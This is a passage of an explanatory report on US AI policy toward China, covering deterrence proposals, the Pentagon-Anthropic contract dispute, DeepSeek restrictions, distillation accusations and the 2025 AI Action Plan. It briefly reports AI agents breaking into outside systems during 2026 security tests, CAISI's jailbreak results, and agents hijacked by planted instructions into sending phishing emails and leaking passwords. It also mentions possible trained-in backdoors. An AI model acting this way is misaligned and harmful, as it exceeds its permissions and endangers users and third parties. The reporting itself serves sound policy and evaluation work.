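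An attack might also lead to war. "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that governments agree in advance on a ladder of responses, from spying up to missile strikes, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a larger one. It also proposes building data centres far from cities and relying on cyberattacks, some of which would look like ordinary faults. But sabotage can't deter a government that mistakes it for a fault, so the attacker has to reveal enough to warn the other side without provoking it.

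History only partly supports the theory. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges without starting a war, but it only delayed the programme. A government can also fear a rival's project and still decide that sabotage is too risky. As Hendrycks and colleagues mention, American officials in the early 1960s seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. They did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

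The threshold for an attack is also unclear. The authors reject AGI as a threshold because people define it in so many ways. They would watch for expert ability in cyberattacks and virology, and above all for fully autonomous AI research. But if AI is already helping to build its successors, as Amodei says, labs may approach full autonomy gradually. Beijing could decide that an American company had crossed the line while Washington thought the company was still far from it. The authors themselves call choosing thresholds a "wicked" problem, meaning one with no fixed solution.

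They deny calling for attacks, and compare their work to Cold War studies of nuclear deterrence. They want the stalemate to end with several countries jointly supervising a slow, careful advance to superintelligence and sharing its benefits.

The paper adopts the safety advocates' view that AI is dangerous whoever builds it, but most of its measures are familiar to hawks: espionage, chip controls, more drones and American chip factories. Hawks will find it harder to accept leaving the best American projects open to Chinese sabotage. Schmidt's support is notable because the AI commission he chaired had mainly asked for more money and faster military use of AI.

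### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, a safety-minded lab, fought over who should control Claude when the military used it. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude in military operations since 2024. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

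In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term. Amodei refused on February 26, arguing in part that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

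Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the government had made two designations under different laws. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, which reached opposite results.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Law | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Federal district court, Northern California | Defense procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Blocked the designation during the case |
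| April 8 | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. | 2018 supply-chain security law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) | Refused to suspend the designation |
| August 27 | Northern California | Defense procurement law | Set the designation aside |
| September 25 | Washington, D.C. | 2018 supply-chain security law | Upheld the designation, 2 to 1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its speech. She noted that the government had also banned defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military, and called the government's record justifying these actions "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

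The appeals judges in Washington were more willing to defer to the Pentagon. In April they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military purchasing during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. In September the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The wording of the laws may also have mattered, since the defense procurement law refers to sabotage by an "adversary", while the 2018 law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person".

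At a hearing in May, two of the judges had made an argument familiar to safety advocates. Gregory Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable", and Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The judges treated this unreliability as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude a supplier it didn't trust, whereas Amodei had cited it to argue against letting AI make decisions to kill.

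Some hawks supported the Pentagon on similar grounds. One was Thayer (2026), who wrote *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He said that a supplier which keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for the armed forces. Commanders do need to know that a system will work in battle. But Anthropic had stated its limits in the contract, and the Pentagon could have bought AI elsewhere without declaring the company a security risk. Thayer himself accepted that a company may decline the government's business.

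Amodei is both a safety advocate and hawkish on China, so the dispute does not divide the two camps neatly. Beall, who helped start the Pentagon's AI centre, told the House China committee in 2025 that the uncontrolled spread of killer robots would be a "dystopian nightmare". A hawk could also object that the Pentagon was giving up one of the best American models while claiming to be in a race.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in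 November, according to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

### Hawks after the 2026 break-ins

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from several American companies broke into outside systems during security tests. Their makers had not intended the damage, and China was not involved. The incidents should have been awkward for anyone who thought the danger lay mainly in China.

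The administration did not slow American developers in response to the break-ins, and Trump dismissed the companies' own calls for restraint. In Congress, the measures hawks pushed hardest to add to the next defense bill were still about chip sales. Amodei's turn against faster development is weak evidence about hawks in government, because he runs a lab and sees its unreleased models.

Worry about misalignment has spread beyond a few people since 2024, but it hasn't become the hawks' main concern. In 2024 the US-China Commission proposed a race to AGI without a plan for controlling the result. A year later, members of both parties were asking about loss of control, and Congress had ordered the Pentagon to study AGI. The hawks who argue most strongly that AI is dangerous no matter who builds it, such as Beall, Schmidt and Wang, tend to have worked closely with the technology. Beall is not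 typical, because he now also represents an advocacy group on AI policy.

Hawks in office have been more willing to discuss the danger than to restrict American companies because of it. The Pentagon committee's report, due in January, could show whether that is changing, especially if the committee recommends limits on the military's own systems.

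## Restrictions on DeepSeek and other Chinese models, 2025 and 2026

Until 2025, hawks mostly tried to keep American AI technology out of China. Then DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released a model that many Americans wanted to use, and hawks also began trying to keep Chinese AI out of the United States.

### R1 and the $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, on January 20, 2025. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 scored 79.8 percent on a hard American high-school mathematics contest, while OpenAI's o1 scored 79.2 percent. Anyone could download R1's weights. Within a week, DeepSeek's chatbot was the top free app in Apple's American App Store.

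Many reports put the cost of R1 at less than $6 million. That figure came from DeepSeek's paper on V3, the general model from which it made R1. The final training run for V3 used 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that this left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries and the further training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later put at $294,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion.

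On January 27 Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, wiping out about $590 billion of market value, then the largest one-day loss by any company in American history. Investors feared that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. They soon changed their minds, and that October Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion.

President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. Opponents of chip controls concluded that the controls had failed, or had even led Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Dario Amodei of Anthropic disagreed in an essay that month. He wrote that training costs fall every year, that V3 was about as good as American models seven to ten months older, and that controls mattered more if each chip could do more.

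Nvidia designed the H800 to fall just below the export limits of October 2022, and the United States stopped its sale to China a year later. R1 is therefore better evidence of a gap in the 2022 rule than of a failure of the 2023 rule. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip bans, not money.

### Bans, bills and a blacklisting on hold

Governments first restricted DeepSeek on their own devices, and broader measures took much longer. The US Navy warned its personnel against using DeepSeek four days after R1 came out, and a week later Texas became the first state to ban it from government devices.

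| What it restricts | Measure | Date | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| State government devices | Bans in Texas, New York, Virginia and other states | From January 31, 2025 | Binding on state agencies |
| Allied government devices | Bans or limits in Taiwan, Australia and South Korea | February 2025 | Binding on government bodies |
| Imports of Chinese AI by anyone | Senator Josh Hawley's decoupling bill | January 2025 | Bill |
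| Federal use of AI from China and other adversaries | No Adversarial AI Act | June 2025 | Bill |
| Defense and intelligence systems | Provisions in the annual defense law | December 2025 | Law |
| Federal civilian agencies | Homeland Security order | Published October 20, 2026 | In force, with possible exceptions |
| Exports to DeepSeek | Proposed Entity List entry | June 2026 | On hold that month |
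| Chinese firms' remote use of American chips | Commerce Department rule | November 16, 2026 | Issued |

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order covers the most agencies. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that Secretary Markwayne Mullin told civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and to remove its products, along with other companies' products developed using its models. He signed the order months before it was published. Bot Mutiny dates the order July 24, while *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) dates it June 26. Agencies had 60 days from the order's issue to request an exception, so if it was issued on July 24, the deadline passed four weeks before the order was published.

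Mullin acted under the 2018 supply-chain security law. The Pentagon used another part of the same law against Anthropic. Under the federal regulations published in the eCFR, such orders bind federal contractors and subcontractors but no other private organisations. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that compliance will be hard to check because DeepSeek's models can be built into other companies' software. Experts cited in The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) say the order may also deter firms that it doesn't bind.

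DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer that Mullin named, so an agency could replace R1 with a model from Alibaba or Moonshot without breaking this order. The No Adversarial AI Act would restrict those models too. Its House sponsors include John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, who lead the House China committee. Under the bill, officials would list AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and agencies could use listed products only for purposes such as research and testing. A company could get off the list by proving that no adversary controlled it.

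Hawley's bill would have gone much further by banning imports of AI technology from China, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Critics said it could make downloading R1 a crime. Some allies did restrict private use. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek in January 2025 to stop processing Italians' data, and its South Korean counterpart got new downloads of the app suspended for about two months.

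A panel from several departments approved putting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms on the Commerce Department's Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Listing DeepSeek would make it harder for Americans to sell to the company but would not stop them from using its models. The department listed Z.ai, then called Zhipu, in January 2025, and Americans can still download its models.

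The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule stops Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely, as the House Select Committee on the CCP explained in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Moolenaar welcomed the rule as a way to protect America's lead.

### Data sent to China

The evidence that DeepSeek's own chatbot sends data to China is strong, because the company states in its privacy policy that it stores users' information there. Chinese law gives the authorities wide powers to demand data from companies. South Korean regulators found that the app had passed information to a subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database that was open to anyone on the internet and held more than a million log entries, including chat histories.

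Nobody has shown publicly that Chinese intelligence used Americans' chats. But government employees can reveal sensitive plans in their questions, and an agency has little to gain from waiting for proof. Johnson notes that American chatbots raise some of the same privacy concerns, but the location of DeepSeek's servers justifies treating it differently.

### Censorship

DeepSeek's models avoid or distort subjects that are sensitive in China. Promptfoo, a company that tests AI models, put 1,360 questions on such subjects to R1 in January 2025, and R1 refused about 85 percent of them. Some of this behaviour comes from the weights, so it persists when Americans run the model themselves. They can also retrain it to answer such questions, as the American search company Perplexity did with a version of R1 it released in February 2025.

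Censorship matters more in a model that explains history than in one that writes software, but it may affect software too. In November 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19 percent of the time in ordinary tests. When the request mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27 percent. CrowdStrike thought the increase was probably an accidental result of political training, not deliberate sabotage.

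### The government's security tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, published an evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. CAISI used 19 sets of tests to compare three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4). It ran DeepSeek's weights on its own servers, so the results do not depend on the company's app.

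In one test, CAISI made openly harmful requests using a common jailbreak, wording meant to get around a model's training to refuse. The updated R1, DeepSeek's most secure model, complied with 94 percent of the requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

CAISI also tested whether the models could be hijacked. It set them up as agents that could act on a computer, then placed malicious instructions in material they had to read. Agents using the updated R1 were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow those instructions. In the simulated environment, some sent phishing emails or gave away passwords. An agency that let an R1 agent read incoming email would be taking a serious risk even if no data went to China.

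DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American ones. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and cybersecurity tasks. CAISI disputed DeepSeek's reputation for low prices, finding that one American model cost 35 percent less on average for similar results.

The evaluation gives a good reason not to use those three models in sensitive work, but weak safeguards are not unique to Chinese models. In an earlier test by Cisco, R1 blocked none of 50 harmful requests, and an open-weight model from Meta blocked 4 percent. CAISI's results are also more than a year old, and DeepSeek has released newer models.

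### The dispute over distillation

Developers distill a model by training another model on its answers. Answers that show each step of the reasoning are especially useful. A developer can acquire some skills this way far more cheaply than through trial and error.

Within days of R1's release, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. It repeated the accusation to Congress in February 2026. The same month, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

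DeepSeek's share was therefore about 1 percent, though it is the company Washington has restricted most. Still, 150,000 well-chosen answers could be valuable, since DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples to train smaller models to imitate R1.

The White House took up the complaint that April. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote a memo accusing China of stealing AI secrets through "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that in July Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model.

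The NSA, CISA and FBI made the most detailed official accusation on September 8 in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They said the companies hid their location behind intermediaries called "transfer stations", spread requests over many services, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it excluded the cost of distilled data.

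Some of the details are inconsistent. The agencies stated that DeepSeek used Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, among others, to train V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025. All three came out after the original R1, which alarmed Washington in January 2025, and GPT-5 appeared only that August. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but it couldn't have used them to train the original R1. The list for Moonshot includes an open-weight OpenAI model, which anyone can run without using OpenAI's service.

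The agencies also asserted that distillation is the "critical core" of Chinese AI development, but they did not measure how much worse the Chinese models would be without the American data. They say the companies extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text). That is a lot for the late stages of training, when a model learns particular skills, but a small fraction of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train V3 alone.

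Beijing rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures if Washington used them to suppress Chinese companies, according to The Washington Times (2026). The commerce ministry made two claims that are hard to reconcile in its answer to the earlier charge against Moonshot. It denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also argued that companies in both countries commonly use the technique, as CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* points out.

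The six companies did not immediately respond to the September advisory, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. A year earlier, DeepSeek had said in *Nature* that it had not deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs, although the web pages it used for V3 contained text that OpenAI's models had written.

Distilling a model against its developer's terms of use is a breach of contract, but it is less clear whether it is also theft. American developers are in an awkward position to complain because artists, authors and publishers are suing them for training on copyrighted work, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes. The security agencies recommended that companies watch for suspicious accounts, share information with each other, and subtly change the answers they give suspected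 copiers. None of these defenses requires a ban on Chinese models, and banning the models from government devices would do little to stop the copying.

### Why open weights make a ban hard

A downloaded model runs on the user's own computers, so it can work offline and sends nothing to its developer. The case for banning DeepSeek's app because of its Chinese servers therefore doesn't apply to R1 running in an American data centre. Microsoft and Amazon offered R1 on their own clouds soon after its release.

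DHS restricted downloaded models anyway because they might contain malware or other weaknesses. Common file formats for weights can prevent hidden programs from running, but a developer could still train a model to misbehave in rare situations, and tests might miss it. Nobody has publicly found a deliberate backdoor of this kind in DeepSeek's models.

Enforcing a general ban would be much harder than removing DeepSeek from government computers. The full R1 has 671 billion weights and needs a powerful server, but DeepSeek also released versions small enough to run on a laptop. Some of these are Llama models, made by the American company Meta, that DeepSeek retrained on R1's answers, so even deciding which models count as Chinese is difficult. The government could order American websites to remove the files, but copies would remain on private computers and foreign sites. Opponents could also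 challenge a law against sharing them on free-speech grounds.

The chip controls may have encouraged Chinese companies to release their models openly. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that firms without the best chips had concentrated on open models that were "good enough". A company that lacks the chips to serve foreign customers can still attract them by letting them run the model on their own chips.

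### How many American firms use Chinese models

Nobody publishes a reliable count of American firms that use Chinese models, and use of downloaded models is hard to track. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz estimated in 2025 that 16 to 24 percent of the start-ups he saw used Chinese models. OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects developers to many models, found that Chinese open models averaged about 13 percent of its traffic over the year to November 2025 and reached nearly 30 percent in some weeks. OpenRouter has customers worldwide, and many large American companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so these figures probably overstate use by American business as a whole.

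Some well-known companies have acknowledged using Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer service relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. In March 2026 the maker of Cursor, a popular American programming tool, admitted that it had built a new model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Customers may not know they are using Chinese AI until a supplier tells them.

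### Safety advocates and open weights

Safety advocates and hawks both worry about powerful Chinese open-weight models, and CAISI's jailbreak results support both groups' concerns. Anthropic has also argued that distillation can pass on an American model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Developers can't control what people do with a model's weights once they are released or stolen.

Safety advocates see the same dangers when the developer is American. Many therefore want any sufficiently capable model tested before its weights become public, and some would ban the release of the most dangerous ones. Hawks who fear theft have reason to oppose open release, while others want strong American open models so that companies around the world don't build on Chinese ones.

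Safety advocates are also divided, because independent researchers need access to weights to study how models work. Banning Chinese models from government devices does little for any of these advocates. It protects officials' data, but a criminal can still download a model for help with a cyberattack.

### China's draft controls of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, China proposed its own export controls in a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of prohibited or restricted exports, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defense, core government work or vital information networks. It would also bar exports of some advanced methods for designing AI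 chips.

Chinese officials called the proposed revision to export controls routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). But they published it during the distillation dispute, and it would let Beijing keep its best technology at home.

If China applied such controls strictly to open weights, it could slow the spread of new Chinese models more effectively than any American ban. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft is much less strict, since it exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The draft would cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not foreigners' use of models through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A foreign company could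 therefore find it harder to run some Chinese models on its own machines, where its data would stay at home, but it could still send its questions to servers in China.

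## The 2025 AI Action Plan and the race with China

While agencies were deciding what to do about DeepSeek, the White House was writing a general AI policy, which it published on July 23, 2025, as "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan." Despite the title, the plan contained several measures that safety advocates wanted, and it did not settle how freely American companies could sell chips to China.

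### From Biden's order to the public comments

President Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025. That order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Three days later Trump signed a replacement, quoted in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The new order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI, and gave his advisers on science, AI and national security 180 days to write a plan.

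The White House (2025) received more than 10,000 public comments by March 15. Just Security compared the main ones and found concern about China in nearly all of them, but the commenters drew very different conclusions from it.

OpenAI (2025) warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and that DeepSeek's R1 showed the American lead to be narrowing. It used the threat to support two requests that would also have helped its own business:

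- **State laws:** OpenAI argued that these were easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. Companies that joined a voluntary federal testing programme should therefore be exempt from state rules on the security of advanced models.
- **Copyright:** Chinese developers probably had the same training data already, so limits on its use would handicap only American companies.

Both arguments have some truth, since a state can do little about a model that people download from China. But OpenAI did not show how much either kind of law would slow it down.

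Anthropic (2025) expected AI that could match Nobel Prize winners in most fields as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It wanted export controls extended to Nvidia's H20 chip. It also proposed that countries with a high risk of smuggling sign agreements with Washington before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. In Anthropic's tests, R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the intent was clearly malicious. Anthropic concluded that the government should be able to test any powerful model, foreign or American. Anthropic too stood to gain, because chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors.

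Others doubted that the controls worked. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wrote that they hurt American companies "without meaningfully slowing China's progress". The Center for a New American Security proposed that the United States release its own versions of open Chinese models with the censorship removed.

Hawks in Congress demanded more. In a June 27 letter to the commerce secretary, published by the House Select Committee on China (2025), John Moolenaar proposed the goal of keeping all advanced American compute out of Chinese hands. In the committee's summary, *The US Must Win the AI Race*, he also called for chips that report which city or state they are in, and warned that AI could help terrorists build biological weapons.

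### What the plan means by winning

The introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) says that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and must win it, as it won the space race. It argues that the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, who was then both secretary of state and national security adviser, signed the introduction.

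Having the largest AI ecosystem is the closest the AI Action Plan comes to a definition of victory. The space race had a clear end point in the Moon landing, but a country with the largest ecosystem one year can lose that position the next. Because this kind of race never ends, officials can always cite it as a reason to hurry.

Defining victory by the size of the American ecosystem also suits chip sellers better than hawks, because selling chips abroad enlarges that ecosystem and withholding them from China does not. David Feith, a China hawk at the Hudson Institute, disputed this measure in Senate testimony a year later. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, argued that large chip sales to China could weaken America's position by helping Chinese companies train better models and export their own AI systems.

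The plan's introduction never names China, and the rest of the plan names it in only three places: a proposal to test Chinese models for censorship and party talking points, a comparison of the two countries' electricity grids, and a section on Chinese influence in international bodies. Elsewhere it refers to "adversaries", "rivals" and "countries of concern". Readers inferred that these meant China. In *The Opportunities and Risks of Trump's AI Action Plan* (Brandt, Duffy and colleagues), Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations described the opening sentence as declaring a race "with China", although that sentence mentions no other country. The administration was negotiating with Beijing over trade that summer, which may explain the drafters' caution.

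### Who wanted which measures

The plan has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The race with China is the main justification for cutting regulation, exempting data centres from some environmental reviews, keeping old power plants open and spreading American technology abroad. It also helps justify support for open-weight models, which the plan says could become global standards.

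The third part of the AI Action Plan gave hawks much of what they wanted. The plan recommended new export controls on the components of chipmaking machines, because existing rules covered mainly the complete machines. It said Washington should consider tariffs on allied countries that sold China what America withheld. It also called for officials to look for hidden backdoors in Chinese models. The plan was weaker on chip location checks, which agencies only had to "explore".

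Safety advocates found three of their own priorities in the plan:

- **Interpretability and control:** DARPA would lead work on understanding how models reach their answers and on keeping them under control.
- **Biosecurity:** Institutions with federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both orders and customers. The government would enforce this and stop relying on suppliers' own assurances.
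- **Incident response:** Agencies would prepare for failures of AI systems that affect important services.

The AI Action Plan justifies some of this work by its military value. It supports interpretability research because commanders can't rely on a system whose behaviour they can't predict. It also calls for testing American models, partly because the dangers found in them would be "a preview" of what adversaries would soon have. These reasons appeal to hawks, but they don't support delaying a useful but risky American model. The plan does not discuss artificial general intelligence or the loss of control over AI.

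Two other measures had their strongest supporters outside both groups. Opponents of regulation wanted pressure on state AI laws, and the AI Action Plan told agencies to consider a state's rules when awarding AI-related money, though it added that Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. Exporters wanted the second measure, help selling the full American package of chips, models and software. Many hawks accept such exports to close allies, but Moolenaar had proposed that no country outside America's defense treaties host more than 10 percent of the compute used to train the most advanced models. Safety advocates have less reason to welcome these exports.

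### How people responded

Hawks liked the plan's proposals on export controls better than the administration's decision that July to let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China. Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA's AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025) reported that Moolenaar criticised the decision the day before the plan came out. Doshi thought the plan left open whether the sales were an exception or the start of a looser policy. Senator Tom Cotton immediately cited the plan's line on location checks to promote his Chip Security Act.

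The plan surprised safety advocates. In Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called it "cautiously promising". Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute welcomed parts of it but regretted its silence on loss of control. In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged the proposals far better than the rhetoric. Transformer acknowledged that some of this warmth came from low expectations. The plan did not require developers to test their models, and Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that nobody had decided what would happen if a test found a serious danger.

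Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* praised the plan's support for research on AI control but objected to sales of H20 chips to China. Anthropic also wanted developers to publish their safety tests, and opposed blocking state AI laws if the federal government failed to act.

Most other companies had fewer reservations. The head of the American Edge Project, which lobbies for technology firms, told Defense One (2025) that the plan would help "beat China". The White House released a collection of endorsements, reprinted by The American Presidency Project, in which Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, praised the plan's clear mission to win the race.

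Some critics rejected the plan's priorities altogether. MeriTalk reported that more than 80 labour, environmental and civil rights groups had signed a rival "People's AI Action Plan", which accused technology and oil companies of writing the rules for their own benefit. Kat Duffy, also of the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that framing AI as a race treated allies as markets to capture, while India and the European Union were trying to depend less on any foreign supplier. Her colleague Sebastian Mallaby worried that the administration was accepting more risk from open-weight models to compete with China.

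### Beijing's rival plan

Three days after Trump's plan came out, Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai and proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released the conference's 13-point plan as the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025).

China's plan described AI as an "international public good" and proposed the United Nations as the main channel for governing it. It promised developing countries help with data centres, training and open-source software. It did not name the United States, but following its call to "reduce and remove technology barriers" would weaken American export controls.

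The two plans have more in common on safety than their language suggests. Both call for more interpretable models, better tests and preparations for emergencies. The Chinese plan also proposes sharing information about risks, and platforms through which countries could recognise each other's safety assessments. Neither plan limits how powerful a model anyone may train. China's proposals are general and mostly voluntary, so they are better evidence of how Beijing wants developing countries to see it than of what it would accept in a treaty.

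A year later, on July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of Li's organisation in Shanghai, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The UN secretary-general attended, but the organisation is outside the UN system, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) noted. That fits awkwardly with the previous year's promise to work mainly through the UN. The United States had meanwhile gathered its own partners. At the June 2026 summit of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI and its supply chains, 35 countries signed a joint statement.

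### What the administration carried out

The fullest audit is the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), which covers the period to August 27, 2026. It divides the plan into 103 recommendations. The administration had completed a public step for seven of them and partly carried out 54. Work was in progress on nine, and the other 33 could not be judged from the public record. The totals slightly overstate the administration's progress, because a task force or a request for information can count as progress.

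The table combines the audit with Feith's testimony of June 2026.

| Measure | Main supporters | Latest result found |
|---|---|---|
| Chip location checks | Hawks | No general requirement; the Chip Security Act was still before Congress in June 2026 |
| Controls on parts of chipmaking machines | Hawks | No major revision of the Biden-era rules by August 2026 |
| Tests of Chinese models | Hawks | Published for models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot |
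| Interpretability and control research | Safety advocates | No new programme described in the audit |
| Screening of DNA orders | Safety advocates | Rules from 2024 still in use, without the promised enforcement |
| Incident response | Safety advocates | No new measure described in the audit |
| Pressure on state laws | Opponents of regulation | Executive order in December 2025; task force to sue states in January 2026 |
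| Export of the full AI package | Exporters | 78 applications, but no package publicly chosen by August 2026 |

The administration went further than its plan on state laws, moving from funding decisions to lawsuits. It did least where hawks and safety advocates had asked for binding rules. The Wilson Center found the best results where a department could meet a goal by publishing something. That fits the tests of Chinese models, but it doesn't fully explain the lack of export controls on chipmaking tools, which the Commerce Department could have written without new money or a vote in Congress. Those controls also needed Japanese and Dutch cooperation, and Washington was wary of provoking Beijing. Feith noted that the administration had shelved a rule against subsidiaries of blacklisted companies after China threatened retaliation.

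Hawks turned to Congress for the rest. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said he wanted to write "pretty much all parts" of the plan into law, according to MeriTalk's *House Foreign Affairs Panel Plans to Soon Codify Trump AI Action Plan*. His committee later approved bills on chipmaking machines, smuggling and the theft of AI models, as the House Select Committee on China announced in *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation*.

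The administration also departed from the plan's voluntary approach to American developers. The drafters had wanted to test models in partnership with the companies, but in June 2026 officials used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models. Whitford and Dress (2026) wrote the following month in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the White House's handling of security flaws had "veered from" the plan and was unsettling markets.

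The race framing itself survived. Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws repeated it, and the government's *AI Action Plan* website includes the promise that "our Nation will win". The website copies the plan's definition of victory almost word for word, but replaces "military" benefits with "security" ones. Kratsios's April 2026 memo on distillation named China. The White House's March 2026 proposals to Congress focused more on domestic concerns, such as children's safety and the effect of data centres on nearby towns, though they also included a national standard to override some state laws.

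In January 2026, Kratsios told the House Science Committee that the plan's top priorities were removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology. He left out the chip controls that hawks wanted and the safety research that had won over the plan's critics.

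## The dispute over selling Nvidia chips to China, April 2025 to October 2026

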